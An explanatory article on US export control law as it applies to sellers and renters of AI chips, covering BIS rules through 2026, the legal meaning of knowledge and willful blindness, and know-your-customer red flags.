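# Legal duties of chip and cloud vendors to know how their AI compute is used

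## Who sells AI computing power and which rules reach them

Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips, which they either buy in servers or rent time on in someone else's data center. This processing power is called compute, and the companies that supply it (chip makers, server makers, distributors and cloud providers) are its vendors. Governments increasingly expect vendors to know who their customers are and what those customers do with the compute. In the United States, most of that expectation comes from export control, the laws that limit which goods and technology may leave the country and who may have them abroad. The most important rules here are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Under the EAR, a vendor can be liable for what it knew about a customer, for deliberately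 avoiding that knowledge and, in a growing number of cases, for not asking.

### From the designer to the tenant

The GB200 NVL72 is a computer for AI work that fills a single rack and holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the company. Nvidia designs the chips and contracts a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. Its main foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. A packager then mounts and tests the chips.

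The foundry's customer is therefore the designer, so that is the company the foundry has to check. BIS set out the procedure in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). When a foundry or packager wants to ship certain advanced chips, BIS presumes that they belong to the most tightly controlled class, the one for data centers. The foundry or packager can overcome this presumption in a few ways, for example by showing that BIS has approved the designer. In November 2026 BIS removed some of these options for designers from countries that need a license, to stop companies there from using chip factories in third countries.

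After packaging, a server maker buys the chips from Nvidia and builds the rack. It has one contract with Nvidia and another with its buyer. The buyer is sometimes the company that runs the data center, but often it is a distributor that resells the rack under its own contract. The data center operator has a purchase contract with whoever sold it the rack and rental contracts with its tenants, the customers who use the chips. A tenant may in turn rent out its hours to somebody else.

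Some data center operators own both the building and the servers, while others lease space and power to companies that bring their own machines. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises operators that own the equipment and lease it out to specify in the lease who will give exporters the information they need for a license. That advice points to a problem along the whole supply chain, where each company usually has contracts only with its direct suppliers and customers. Nvidia knows what its chip can do, but it may be three or four contracts away from the person who logs in to use it.

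### Export, reexport, transfer and license

Suppose the server maker builds the rack in California and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to an operator in Malaysia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, the shipment out of the United States is an export. The shipment from Singapore to Malaysia is a reexport because it goes from one foreign country to another. If the rack only passes through Singapore on its way to Malaysia, the shipment out of the United States already counts as an export to Malaysia.

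The third term, in-country transfer, means a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. For example, the Malaysian operator would make an in-country transfer by handing the rack to another company in Malaysia.

When a company in Shenzhen rents a rack in Malaysia over the internet, the chips stay in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could therefore lawfully rent them, with some exceptions for military uses, until BIS tightened the rules in November 2026.

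The foreign direct product rules in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia. Under the rule for advanced computing, a chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule applies to shipments anywhere in the world.

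Falling under the EAR does not by itself mean that the seller needs permission. A license is BIS's permission for a transaction, and whether the seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Two lists do much of the sorting:

- Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them. The chip rules treat Macau in the same way.
- The Entity List names particular foreign companies and institutions. A seller needs a license to supply them, often even with goods that their neighbors can buy freely.

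A seller of AI chips needs a license to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. This has been required since November 2023, and BIS restated it on May 31, 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), it did so because it was unclear whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips there. Since November 2026, most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a license whoever the buyer is, except that buyers with an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports.

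Which chips are "advanced" depends largely on total processing performance, or TPP. To get it, one multiplies a chip's speed in teraFLOPS (trillions of calculations a second) by the length in bits of the numbers it calculates with. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* gives the B200, one of the Blackwell chips, 2,250 teraFLOPS at 16 bits:

2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP

The chips in the NVL72 run a little faster, at 2,500 teraFLOPS, so each counts for 40,000 and the rack of 72 for 2,880,000. The remote-access control of November 2026 starts above a total of 12,000,000. Four racks total 11,520,000, just under that threshold, and a fifth would exceed it.

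Nvidia designed the H20 as a weakened chip that would comply with the export rules, according to the Institute for Progress. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368 by TechPowerUp's figures. TPP measures theoretical performance, however, and SemiAnalysis judged the H20 better in practice than Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has more than twice the TPP.

### Does it matter what the seller knew?

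If an export rule applies because of the item and its destination, or because the buyer is on the Entity List, a sale without the necessary license breaks the rule whatever the seller believed. This is called strict liability. For example, a distributor in Singapore might reexport a rack to a Malaysian operator without a license because it relied on forged papers stating that the operator belongs to a company in Texas, which would exempt the sale. The distributor can face a civil penalty even though it acted in good faith.

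Commerce held the delivery company FedEx liable under a provision against causing, aiding or abetting a violation, even though FedEx had been unaware of any violation, JD Supra reports. FedEx argued that courts have always taken "aiding and abetting" to require knowledge, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected that argument in July 2022. Congress had written "willfully" into the criminal provision but had not included any state of mind in the civil one. The same court had also held earlier, in *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, that "causing" a violation does not require knowledge.

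The ruling is somewhat narrow. FedEx claimed that Commerce was acting wholly outside its powers, which succeeds only against a clear departure from the statute, so the judges did not have to decide whether Commerce's reading was the best one. They also noted that the statute lets Commerce consider a violator's culpability when it sets civil penalties, so an innocent seller is still liable but can argue for a smaller fine.

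Other prohibitions apply only if the seller had knowledge of a forbidden use or user, which under the EAR includes awareness that such a use or user is highly probable. Suppose the rack goes to an operator in Norway, where the sale needs no license, and a tenant there uses it to design missiles for a D:5 country. Whether the seller broke the law depends on whether it knew about the missiles.

One rule of this kind, General Prohibition 10, applies to more than the seller. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Morgan Lewis observes that, for a data center, this covers almost everything one can do with a chip over its lifetime. A bank that lends against the racks is also at risk, as is an operator that bought its racks innocently but later learns that somebody smuggled them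 in.

To convict someone of a crime under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, which lists violations and penalties, prosecutors must also show that the accused acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

A hardware seller can check the chip, the destination country and the Entity List before shipping, and strict liability gives it good reason to do so. A cloud provider has fewer fixed facts to check. The rules that matter most to it, including the November 2026 control on remote access, are end-use rules that depend on knowledge. The hard disputes over cloud providers are therefore mostly about what the provider knew or should have found out.

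### The AI chip rules since 2022

The controls began on October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain chip-making equipment, along with sales for Chinese supercomputers. A year later it issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which redefined which chips are controlled and extended the controls to more countries. BIS presented the update as closing loopholes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS made more amendments in December 2024.

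In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS went much further with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies and large American cloud companies would have had access to far more compute than everyone else, a scheme Morgan Lewis compares to wartime rationing. The rule also put the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

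The Diffusion Rule was never enforced. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, as Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reported. The press release did not repeal the regulation, which stayed in the official code for another eighteen months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release counted as a rule, the law firm Pillsbury notes. Companies also could not tell which older requirements survived. Exporters therefore wondered whether BIS was still enforcing the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia, which predated the Diffusion Rule.

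In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell China Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, and began to decide case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It attached conditions, including independent testing in the United States and proof that the recipient had adequate security procedures. According to Morgan Lewis, the exporter also had to make the Chinese recipient screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

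BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that it had "never been enforced". The same document added the remote-access control and the license requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries. (It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier documents said AI, because a 2026 executive order requires it.) According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the January 2025 provision that gives the foreign direct product rule worldwide reach for advanced chips, which brings the chip made in Taiwan under American law.

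### Two different worries

People who want vendors to know their customers are usually worried about one of two dangers, which are easy to confuse.

The first concern is evasion of export controls. A Chinese company barred from buying advanced chips can set up a subsidiary in a third country, find a distributor willing to ignore the restrictions, or rent the chips remotely. BIS fears that the compute will support a rival's armed forces and intelligence services, and its November 2026 rule mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The risk depends mainly on who the customer is and where it comes from.

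The second worry is that a customer might rent a great deal of compute and train a model that helps people make biological weapons, or one that its developers cannot control. This worry applies to American companies as much as foreign ones.

US law covers the first danger far more than the second. If the Ohio company rents NVL72 racks in Ohio from an American cloud provider, no chip leaves the country, no buyer is from a D:5 country, and nobody involved is on the Entity List. The provider needs no export license, however alarming the model, unless a foreign weapons or military program is involved. A French company that rents racks in France is in much the same position. Those chips fall under the EAR, but France is not a restricted destination and the rules do not restrict ordinary AI training there.

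The two worries overlap in one case. In May 2025 BIS warned that giving companies from D:5 countries access to advanced chips for training AI models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and that a vendor that knows of such a use needs a license. In that case the training matters only because of the customer it is for. The Diffusion Rule came closer to addressing the second worry than anything else in the EAR, since it dealt with very large clusters of chips and with the most capable models as such. But it limited only what could go abroad, so it would not have stopped anyone from training a dangerous model in the United States.

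## What it means in law to know, and to avoid knowing

Some export rules apply only to a vendor that has "knowledge", a word that covers more in law than in ordinary speech. In the case of the rack in Norway whose tenant designs missiles for China, everything turns on what the vendor's staff had in mind when they shipped. American lawyers use six notions to describe the possibilities:

| State of mind | Meaning | The seller of the Norwegian rack |
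|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Certainty, or something very close to it | The operator's manager told the seller about the missile work |
| Awareness of a high probability | Belief that a fact is very likely true, without certainty | The seller noticed that the tenant shares an address with a Chinese missile institute |
| Willful blindness | The same belief, plus deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | Having noticed the address, the seller asked the operator to stop sending tenant lists |
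| Recklessness | Awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk, and going ahead anyway | The seller had heard that some of the operator's tenants did military work, and shipped regardless |
| Negligence | Ignorance of a risk that a careful person would have noticed | A routine check would have turned up the tenant, and the seller made no check |
| Reason to know | Possession of facts from which a reasonable person would draw the conclusion | The tenant list and the institute's address were both in the seller's files, and nobody compared them |

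This section uses the terms willful blindness, recklessness and negligence as the Supreme Court did in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which Rantanen (2011) summarized.

American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, distinguishes "reason to know" from "should have known" by whether the person had a duty to investigate. Someone with reason to know already has facts that point to the truth, while someone who should have known may have none of those facts but had a duty to find out. Much of the argument over know-your-customer rules is about whether compute vendors should have such a duty.

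### Jewell

The leading American case on deliberate ignorance is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger who gave his name only as Ray approached Jewell and a friend in a Tijuana bar and offered $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend, who testified that "it didn't sound right to me," refused, but Jewell took the job. He later told a drug agent that he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He saw an odd empty space in the trunk and did not investigate it. At the border, officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

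Jewell testified that he had not known he was carrying drugs. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if they believed this, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeals judges upheld the conviction. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people commonly "know" things of which they are not absolutely certain. They also thought that if the law required certainty, drug traffickers would take full advantage of ignorance as a defense.

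The majority took its definition from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless that person "actually believes" the opposite. The Supreme Court had already used this definition in three cases between 1969 and 1973. In one, it said that heroin dealers will learn that their product is smuggled unless they practice "a studied ignorance to which they are not entitled".

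The Code's drafters limited the definition to existing facts and left out the future results of a defendant's own conduct. They called whether to treat such cases as recklessness or knowledge "a subtle but important question". The limit would matter a great deal for chip sellers, because a customer's misuse usually happens after the chips ship.

Judges in the western states now use the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*. Under it, jurors may find that a defendant knew a fact if the defendant was aware of a high probability of it and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the fact was false, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

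The British scholar Glanville Williams, whom the Jewell majority quoted with approval, thought a person was willfully blind only if he "wanted in the event to be able to deny knowledge". But the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Heredia* (2007) that prosecutors need not prove that motive. A judge may tell jurors to consider an innocent reason for not looking, but does not have to. This could affect a cloud provider that declines to look at customers' work in order to protect their privacy. The reason is respectable, but under *Heredia* it does not automatically clear a provider that already thinks a crime highly probable.

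### Global-Tech

According to *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Savage and McCrary, 2012), the Supreme Court first expressly approved the doctrine of willful blindness in 2011, in a patent case about deep fryers. SEB, a French appliance maker, held an American patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Sunbeam, an American competitor, ordered fryers from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not mention that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no infringement.

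To hold Pentalpha liable for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent, SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew of the infringement. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as proof of knowledge. According to the law firm White & Case, the Supreme Court thought this standard too close to recklessness because it required only a risk of infringement and no active effort to avoid the truth.

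The Court replaced it with two requirements, which Day Pitney's *The Supreme Court Retools the Test for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) also reports. The defendant must subjectively believe that a fact is highly probable, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. "Subjectively" means that the defendant's own belief counts, not what a sensible person would have believed. The Court found that Pentalpha met both requirements. Pentalpha knew that SEB's fryer was a valuable innovation, it chose to copy a model made for a foreign market, and the Court could think of no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to be able to deny knowledge later.

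*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and criminal courts have since used its two requirements.

### The definition in the export rules

BIS defines knowledge for the EAR in § 772.1, and the entry is only a few lines long:

- "Know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" are variants of the same term. On a literal reading, an export rule that mentions "reason to know" therefore uses this definition and not the ordinary one in the table.
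- Knowledge includes "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur". This is actual knowledge.
- It also includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS gives no percentage, and although BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed "more likely than not" instead, the old phrase is still there.
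- Such awareness "is inferred" when there is evidence of "conscious disregard" of facts that the person knew. An example would be a salesman who reads that the buyer's tenant is a missile institute and ships anyway.
- It is also inferred from "willful avoidance of facts", as when the salesman asks the buyer to leave the tenant's name off the form.

The phrase "high probability" in the EAR comes from anti-bribery law. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, and Congress worried about managers who paid an agent to win a contract and avoided learning how he did it. A congressional report, quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights, called this the "head-in-the-sand" problem. Under the *Anti-Bribery Provisions of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2015), awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists counts as knowledge of it. Congress added this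 wording in 1988 and BIS has had its version since 1996, according to *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, by the trade lawyers Carlson and Huneke. Both texts also include the words "substantially certain to occur".

One important difference is that Congress kept the Model Penal Code's exception for a person who actually believes that the circumstance does not exist, while BIS left it out. BIS also extended "high probability" to future events, which the Code's drafters had declined to do.

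The bribery cases give some idea of how prosecutors prove awareness. Frederick Bourke invested in a venture in Azerbaijan that turned out to involve bribery, and Compliance Week's *Deliberate Ignorance and the FCPA* treats his case as confirmation that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act covers conscious avoidance. The evidence that Carlson and Huneke list from the 2011 appeal was circumstantial. Bourke knew that corruption was pervasive in the country, especially in sales of state property, and he knew of press reports accusing his partner of corruption. He also put shell companies between himself and that partner. Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to build cases the same way, using its published lists of red flags (abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be headed for a forbidden use, user or destination) as proof that exporters had fair warning.

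### Where the export standard is easier to meet

Under *Global-Tech*, willful blindness requires both believing that a fact is highly probable and acting to avoid confirming it. Under the EAR, awareness of a high probability is itself knowledge, and avoidance is one kind of evidence of that awareness. If a sales manager ships a rack believing that it will very probably serve a missile program, BIS does not need to show that the manager took steps to stay ignorant.

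Courts have had few chances to decide whether "conscious disregard of facts" in the EAR includes recklessness, because most BIS cases end in settlements. The phrase sounds much like the "deliberate indifference to a known risk" that the Supreme Court rejected. The history supports a narrower reading, since the congressional report on the bribery statute treated "conscious disregard" as another name for willful blindness. The grammar does too, because the EAR treats the disregard as evidence of awareness, not a substitute for it. But the EAR's wording is strong. It says awareness "is" inferred from such evidence, while a nearly identical Commerce definition in the rules for reclaiming chip subsidies, the eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*, says it "can be" inferred.

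Section 772.1 also lacks the Model Penal Code's exception for honest belief, which may matter. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, pointed out that a person can see a high probability of infringement and still conclude that there is none (excerpted in Blackman 2011, *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*). The exception protects that person. Even without it, a judge might reason that someone sincerely convinced of the opposite is not "aware" of any high probability.

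Criminal prosecutors must prove the defendant's awareness beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas in an administrative case BIS only has to show that it was more likely than not.

The Treasury Department, which runs American financial sanctions, typically uses a "knowledge or reason to know" standard and does not define knowledge in terms of "high probability". Carlson and Huneke call this standard less elastic than the EAR's. That seems doubtful, at least on the ordinary meaning of the words, because the Treasury can succeed by showing that the facts in a company's possession pointed to the conclusion, even if nobody there drew it.

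### What "willfully" adds

A company that knowingly violates export controls can face a civil penalty, but knowledge alone is not enough for a criminal conviction. Under the penalty section of the Export Control Reform Act (*§ 4819. Penalties* in the U.S. Code), Commerce can fine a company for a knowing violation up to $300,000, a figure it adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For racks worth $10 million, the fine could reach $20 million. Commerce can also bar the company from exporting.

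A conviction requires that the accused acted "willfully", a word the Act does not define. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about a man who sold guns without a license, the Supreme Court held that a person acts willfully if he knows that his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know which law he is breaking. If the seller of the Norwegian rack knew about the missiles but sincerely thought that sales to Norway were unrestricted, BIS could fine the company for a knowing violation, but prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone. If the seller had relabeled the crates to hide the buyer's name, that would be good evidence that it knew the sale was illegal.

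The Act uses a reasonable-person test in one place. Anyone who has made a statement to Commerce about a license must correct it immediately on receiving information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that something material had changed. If a vendor named one user in its license application and then receives an email showing that somebody else has taken over the racks, it cannot excuse a failure to correct the application by saying that nobody at the company realized the user had changed.

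### When does a company know something?

Because a company has no mind of its own, American courts usually treat what an employee learns on the job as the company's knowledge. In criminal cases, the employee must also have acted at least partly for the company's benefit. In its guidance on the knowledge standard, which "does not change or interpret the EAR", BIS advises exporters to make sure that what employees notice reaches senior officials, and warns that failing to do so could count as a form of self-blinding.

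The Amplifier Research case shows how hard it is to decide when a company knows something. Timothy Gormley, who ran the company's export controls, invented license numbers, falsified paperwork and lied to colleagues about whether the required licenses existed. A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. BIS also charged the company, which had never audited his work, and one of the charges was acting with knowledge. The company settled for a suspended fine of $500,000 and a promise to conduct an audit. Export Law Blog objected that neither the definition of knowledge nor the list of violations covers when a company knows something, and argued that senior managers would need to have ignored red flags for the company to have knowledge. Some readers replied that never conducting an audit might itself be "willful avoidance of facts".

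The blog's proposal would let a company stay ignorant by keeping bad news from its managers, whereas the usual rule does not require a manager to know. The rule has an exception for employees who act entirely against their employer, but Gormley's forgeries got Amplifier's goods shipped, so BIS had fairly strong grounds for attributing his knowledge to the company. The argument based on missing audits is much weaker. A company that trusts its export manager and never checks on him may be foolish, but it has not avoided a fact that it suspects.

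Courts disagree more sharply about collective knowledge, the theory that a company knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows enough. Savage and McCrary list it among the ways prosecutors try to avoid proving knowledge. The best-known case supporting it is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and a customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller checks at once. The trial judge told the jurors to add together what all the employees knew. The appeals court approved, reasoning that a large company that divides work among its employees also divides up its knowledge. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected this reasoning in a fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. It held that pooling innocent employees' knowledge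 could not prove that the company had guilty knowledge.

A warning can also come from outside the company. Unisol International sold thermal cameras to buyers in Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the necessary licenses. One of its customers had earlier told Unisol that the US government had stopped the customer's own shipment of similar cameras to Ecuador. BIS treated this warning as proof of knowledge, and Unisol agreed to a $250,000 penalty, $100,000 of which BIS would waive if the company committed no further violations. The lawyer George Thompson, in *Yet Another U.S. Exporter Penalized for Unlicensed Exports*, observed that BIS never addressed whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning. If somebody had read it, knowledge would be easy to show. If a clerk had filed it unopened, nobody at Unisol would have been aware of the problem, though a habit of leaving such letters unopened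 could count as avoiding knowledge. Because Unisol settled, BIS did not have to prove which had happened.

### Does the doctrine punish carelessness?

Kennedy had raised this objection long before *Global-Tech*, in his dissent as a Ninth Circuit judge in *Jewell*. He worried that jurors would convict because a reasonable man would have searched the car properly. The jury instruction did not require them to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that there were drugs in the car, or to acquit him if he actually believed there were none. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. The child may well decide to take it home without learning what is inside, and he is entirely innocent. Kennedy wrote that true ignorance, however unreasonable, cannot make someone guilty of a crime that requires knowledge.

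The majority replied that the instruction already excluded carelessness. Jewell's ignorance could be "solely and entirely" the result of his wish to avoid the truth only if he knew facts that made the presence of drugs all but certain. Neither reckless disregard nor a suspicion he failed to follow up would have been enough, and the trial judge had rejected the government's request for a negligence theory. The majority also accused the dissenters of assuming that "knowingly" means with certainty, when the court had to decide what the word meant.

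Courts have largely accepted Kennedy's safeguards while rejecting his conclusion about Jewell. The Ninth Circuit's present instruction includes both high probability and actual belief, and the Supreme Court said explicitly in *Global-Tech* that recklessness and negligence are not enough. This is a good statement of criminal law, but it is less reassuring about proof. Jurors cannot observe what a defendant knew, and the obvious way to argue that someone must have known is to argue that any sensible person would have.

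The objection has more force against the export rules, because § 772.1 contains neither the exception for honest belief nor the warning about negligence. Thompson's advice to exporters shows how easily a knowledge standard can turn into a negligence standard. He proposes that exporters take into account all facts "reasonably available to them", including whatever the manufacturer has posted on its website. This is sensible business practice, but a seller who never visited the website has been careless without disregarding a known fact or avoiding a suspected one.

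### Four vendors

Suppose four vendors each sell the rack to the Norwegian operator, whose tenant really is designing missiles for China.

Suppose a vendor never asks customers how they will use its products. Its order page requests only a delivery address and payment, and nothing in the operator's order looks odd. Nobody at the vendor thinks missile work is probable, so the vendor has no knowledge under the EAR or *Global-Tech* and is at worst negligent. BIS's guidance does not require exporters to check a customer's statements unless there is a red flag or a rule expressly requires it. If instead the order came from an email address at a Chinese rocket academy, and a clerk noticed but shipped without asking, BIS could infer awareness from the disregard of a known fact. The vendor would still have an argument under *Global-Tech*, because merely failing to ask may not be a deliberate action.

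Another vendor sends its sales staff a memo telling them not to ask what customers will do with the racks. The memo is a deliberate step, but whether the vendor was willfully blind depends on what the manager who wrote it believed. If customers had complained about intrusive questions and the manager had no suspicions, he is in the position of the child with the package. If he wrote it the day after a colleague told him that the Norwegian operator probably had a missile designer among its tenants, he meets both of the Supreme Court's requirements. BIS can establish knowledge more easily, since it can treat the memo as avoidance and infer awareness from it. In its guidance, BIS warns against almost exactly this kind of memo and says that such a policy usually increases the penalty.

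A vendor that asks about the end user can still be liable. For example, a salesman may ask who will use a rack of 72 of the world's fastest AI chips and be told that the tenant is a salmon farm with eleven employees, which needs them to count fish. He records the answer and ships the rack. In a criminal trial, the question would be whether he believed the answer, and a jury that thought he did could not find that he knew about the missiles. But the EAR has no express defense for an honest but unreasonable belief, and the vendor now knows that it received an implausible answer. It may even be worse off than if it had never asked, which gives vendors a reason not to ask. If the salesman asked only to have something in the file, his conduct is fairly comparable to Pentalpha's.

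Carlson and Huneke advise that, to be safe, an exporter who sees red flags needs to establish "actual knowledge" that no evasion will happen. The legal definition of knowledge requires less. The salesman had to learn only enough that a forbidden use was no longer highly probable, and a call to the salmon farm might have settled that.

A vendor's lawyers might approve a sale on clean paperwork, only for a support engineer repairing the rack's cooling months later to see that the tenant is simulating warheads for a Chinese institute. Because looking after customers' machines is the engineer's job, the law treats the company as knowing too, even if the engineer tells nobody. The original sale does not become unlawful, because the company did not know at the time. But the next spare part it sends for the rack is a new export, made with knowledge.

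The case is much harder if the engineer sees only simulations of an object entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound and assumes the tenant is a European space company. The sales manager has learned that the tenant belongs to a Chinese state aerospace group but thinks it uses the rack for accounting. Either would be alarmed to learn what the other knows. The company has knowledge under the reasoning in *Bank of New England*, but not under the 2010 ruling from Washington. BIS could try to avoid this dispute by arguing that the vendor blinded itself when it gave its engineers no way to report what they see. To show willful avoidance, it would need evidence that somebody chose this arrangement so as not to hear from them. If nobody thought about it, the vendor was only negligent.

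## How chip sellers must check their buyers

Since 1996, BIS has built a duty to ask questions on top of the definition of knowledge, to discourage sellers from protecting themselves by staying ignorant of their customers. Without that duty, a vendor that never asked would be negligent at worst, and the export rules that depend on knowledge do not punish negligence.

A chip seller's duty to check a buyer begins only when something looks wrong, such as a new customer's address being a mail-forwarding shop. A seller that ignores such a sign is liable only if the sale was unlawful, so it breaks no rule by shipping without asking if the servers end up with a lawful user such as a hospital.

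Sellers of AI chips also have reason to identify a buyer's ultimate parent because strict liability applies to the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. A seller that does not do so risks a civil penalty even if nothing looked wrong.

### Six steps

The procedure is in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an appendix to the EAR that contains the agency's "Know Your Customer" guidance:

1. Look for red flags. BIS gives the example of a customer who orders equipment that runs on 120 volts for a country with 220.
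2. If there is a red flag, ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If there is none, the seller may rely on what the customer tells it.
3. Do not cut off information that would normally reach the company. The memo telling salesmen not to ask about end uses, from the previous section, breaks this rule.
4. Make sure that employees know what to do with a red flag, so that it reaches somebody senior enough to stop the sale.
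5. Look at everything again after asking, and decide whether the answers explain the red flag.
6. If doubts remain, drop the sale, or send BIS all the information, usually as a license application, and wait.

Under the second step, a seller does not have to search for red flags, because BIS refers to those in information "that comes to your firm". The fifth step is harsher because BIS does not specify how good an explanation has to be, and a seller that accepts a poor one risks BIS later treating it as having known.

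A seller that follows all six steps can still be liable, because the guidance does not change the regulations. BIS (2004) proposed deleting the sentence that makes this clear and offering a safe harbor (protection from liability) to exporters who followed a procedure based on the red flags, but the sentence remains in the guidance. A seller can use its record of questions and answers to argue that it did not know, but the record is not a complete defense.

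BIS has a long list of red flags. Some are common sense, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine installation, or a freight company being named as the final destination. Others concern chip factories. Uncertainty about who will finally own or use the goods is a very important red flag for AI hardware. BIS gives the example of a distributor with no factory ordering chip-making equipment, and adds that the uncertainty is especially serious for advanced computing items, whose sellers would typically know the user.

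BIS often changes its list of red flags. In November 2026 it deleted one about cloud providers that help foreign customers train the most advanced closed AI models (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The strictest red flag, added in September 2025, applies when a seller knows that a foreign party to the sale has an owner on the Entity List. The seller would have to determine the size of the owner's share, and if it could not, it would need a license wherever a sale to the owner itself would require one. BIS suspended this provision in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 (BIS, 2026, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*).

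### After a violation

The six steps apply before a sale. General Prohibition Ten, which bars dealing in an item with knowledge of a violation, also covers chips that have already been diverted, even if the seller had no part in the original violation.

For example, a server maker sells twenty racks to a distributor in Thailand, and a year later an unfamiliar company in Shenzhen asks it to repair one of them. The server maker had no part in moving the rack to Shenzhen, but BIS lists uncertainty about an item's license history as a red flag. One sign of trouble is that BIS would have presumptively denied a license for that user, so a license was probably never granted. The server maker must resolve the matter before it repairs, upgrades or maintains the rack. If it doesn't, the repair alone can break the law.

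BIS described the risk to lenders in October 2024 guidance. Davis Polk explains that a bank can have the necessary knowledge if it finances a deal despite red flags, such as the involvement of a restricted party. BIS does not impose a blanket ban on banks serving customers on its lists, but it recommends that they give a listing heavy weight.

General Prohibition Ten gives a vendor a strong reason to stop helping once it learns of a violation, but much less reason to look for one. For example, a server maker with no sign that its servers have gone to Shenzhen can keep servicing its Thai distributor in good conscience, even if the servers are there.

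### Red flags for AI chips

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a list written for this trade. The red flags in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) are these:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or received some and then many more afterwards.
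- The customer gives a home address, and no other place of use, for more chips than a private person could need.
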